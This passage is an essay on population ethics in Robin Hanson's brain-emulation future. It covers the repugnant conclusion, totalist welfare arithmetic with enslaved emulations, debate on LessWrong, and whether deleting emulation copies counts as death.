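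Hanson rejects the label "repugnant", and some philosophers agree with him. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives four arguments for the conclusion and claims that the opposition relies on an intuition that may be distorted in several ways. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* discusses whether the intuition just reflects how little people in rich countries care about those living near subsistence. Its informal poll of readers suggested that something other than the huge number of mediocre lives puts people off, but fewer than 4% of readers voted.

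The value of this outcome depends heavily on the quality of the emulations' lives. Suppose ten billion humans have 100 units of well-being each, for a total of 1 trillion, and a 10,000-fold increase in population gives about 100 trillion emulations. If each emulation has 1 unit, they add 100 trillion, and a totalist should think the new world about 100 times as good. If each has −1, they subtract 100 trillion, and it would have been far better never to create them. Nobody can measure well-being accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

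Total welfare can also be high when some lives are terrible. Suppose 0.5% of the emulations are slaves with −100 units each, and the rest have 1 unit each. The slaves number 500 billion, or 50 for every human, and subtract 50 trillion units from the total. The others add 99.5 trillion, so a totalist still prefers this world to one with only the humans. According to *The Very Repugnant Conclusion*, this kind of result is harder to accept than Parfit's original conclusion.

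Hanson's comparison is easier to defend than Parfit's because the emulations don't replace the happy humans. Someone who rejects it has to think that the emulations' lives are bad, that humans would lose too much, or that adding lives worth living can make a world worse.

Hanson's critics on the forum LessWrong would rather there were fewer but better lives. One would accept a future without anyone like himself if it avoided a world with so much death and so little individual choice. Hanson suggested that such critics must think most people in history should never have existed. The critic answered that he wished those people had lived better lives, and that people can use a moral theory to make choices about the future without using it to judge the past.

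Commenting on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that abundance for everyone requires strict population limits, which give plenty to those who already exist and the worst possible poverty to those who don't yet. This argument persuades only people who think someone can be poor by never existing. His critics, in turn, must assume that a singleton or some other arrangement could limit copying without making things worse.

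Hanson advises people to consider the new era from the point of view of its typical residents before disowning their descendants. He compares people who would reject that future to foragers who despised farming. But he says that if they still feel compelled to reject it after studying it in detail, he can't confidently tell them they are wrong. Competition would favour emulations who value life even when it is hard, so their approval would be weak evidence that their lives are good for anyone who thinks a good life requires more than contentment.

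Even a peaceful outcome could be a catastrophe under some views of death and consciousness. If a billion emulations run at 1,000 times human speed and fresh copies replace them every four subjective hours, six trillion copies end each day. Hanson would compare each ending to forgetting a party, but someone who thinks each copy is a separate person with an interest in going on living would count each as a death, and the daily total would far exceed the deaths in any war. If Bostrom's unconscious economy replaced every conscious mind, anyone who thinks that only conscious lives have value would consider it as bad as extinction.
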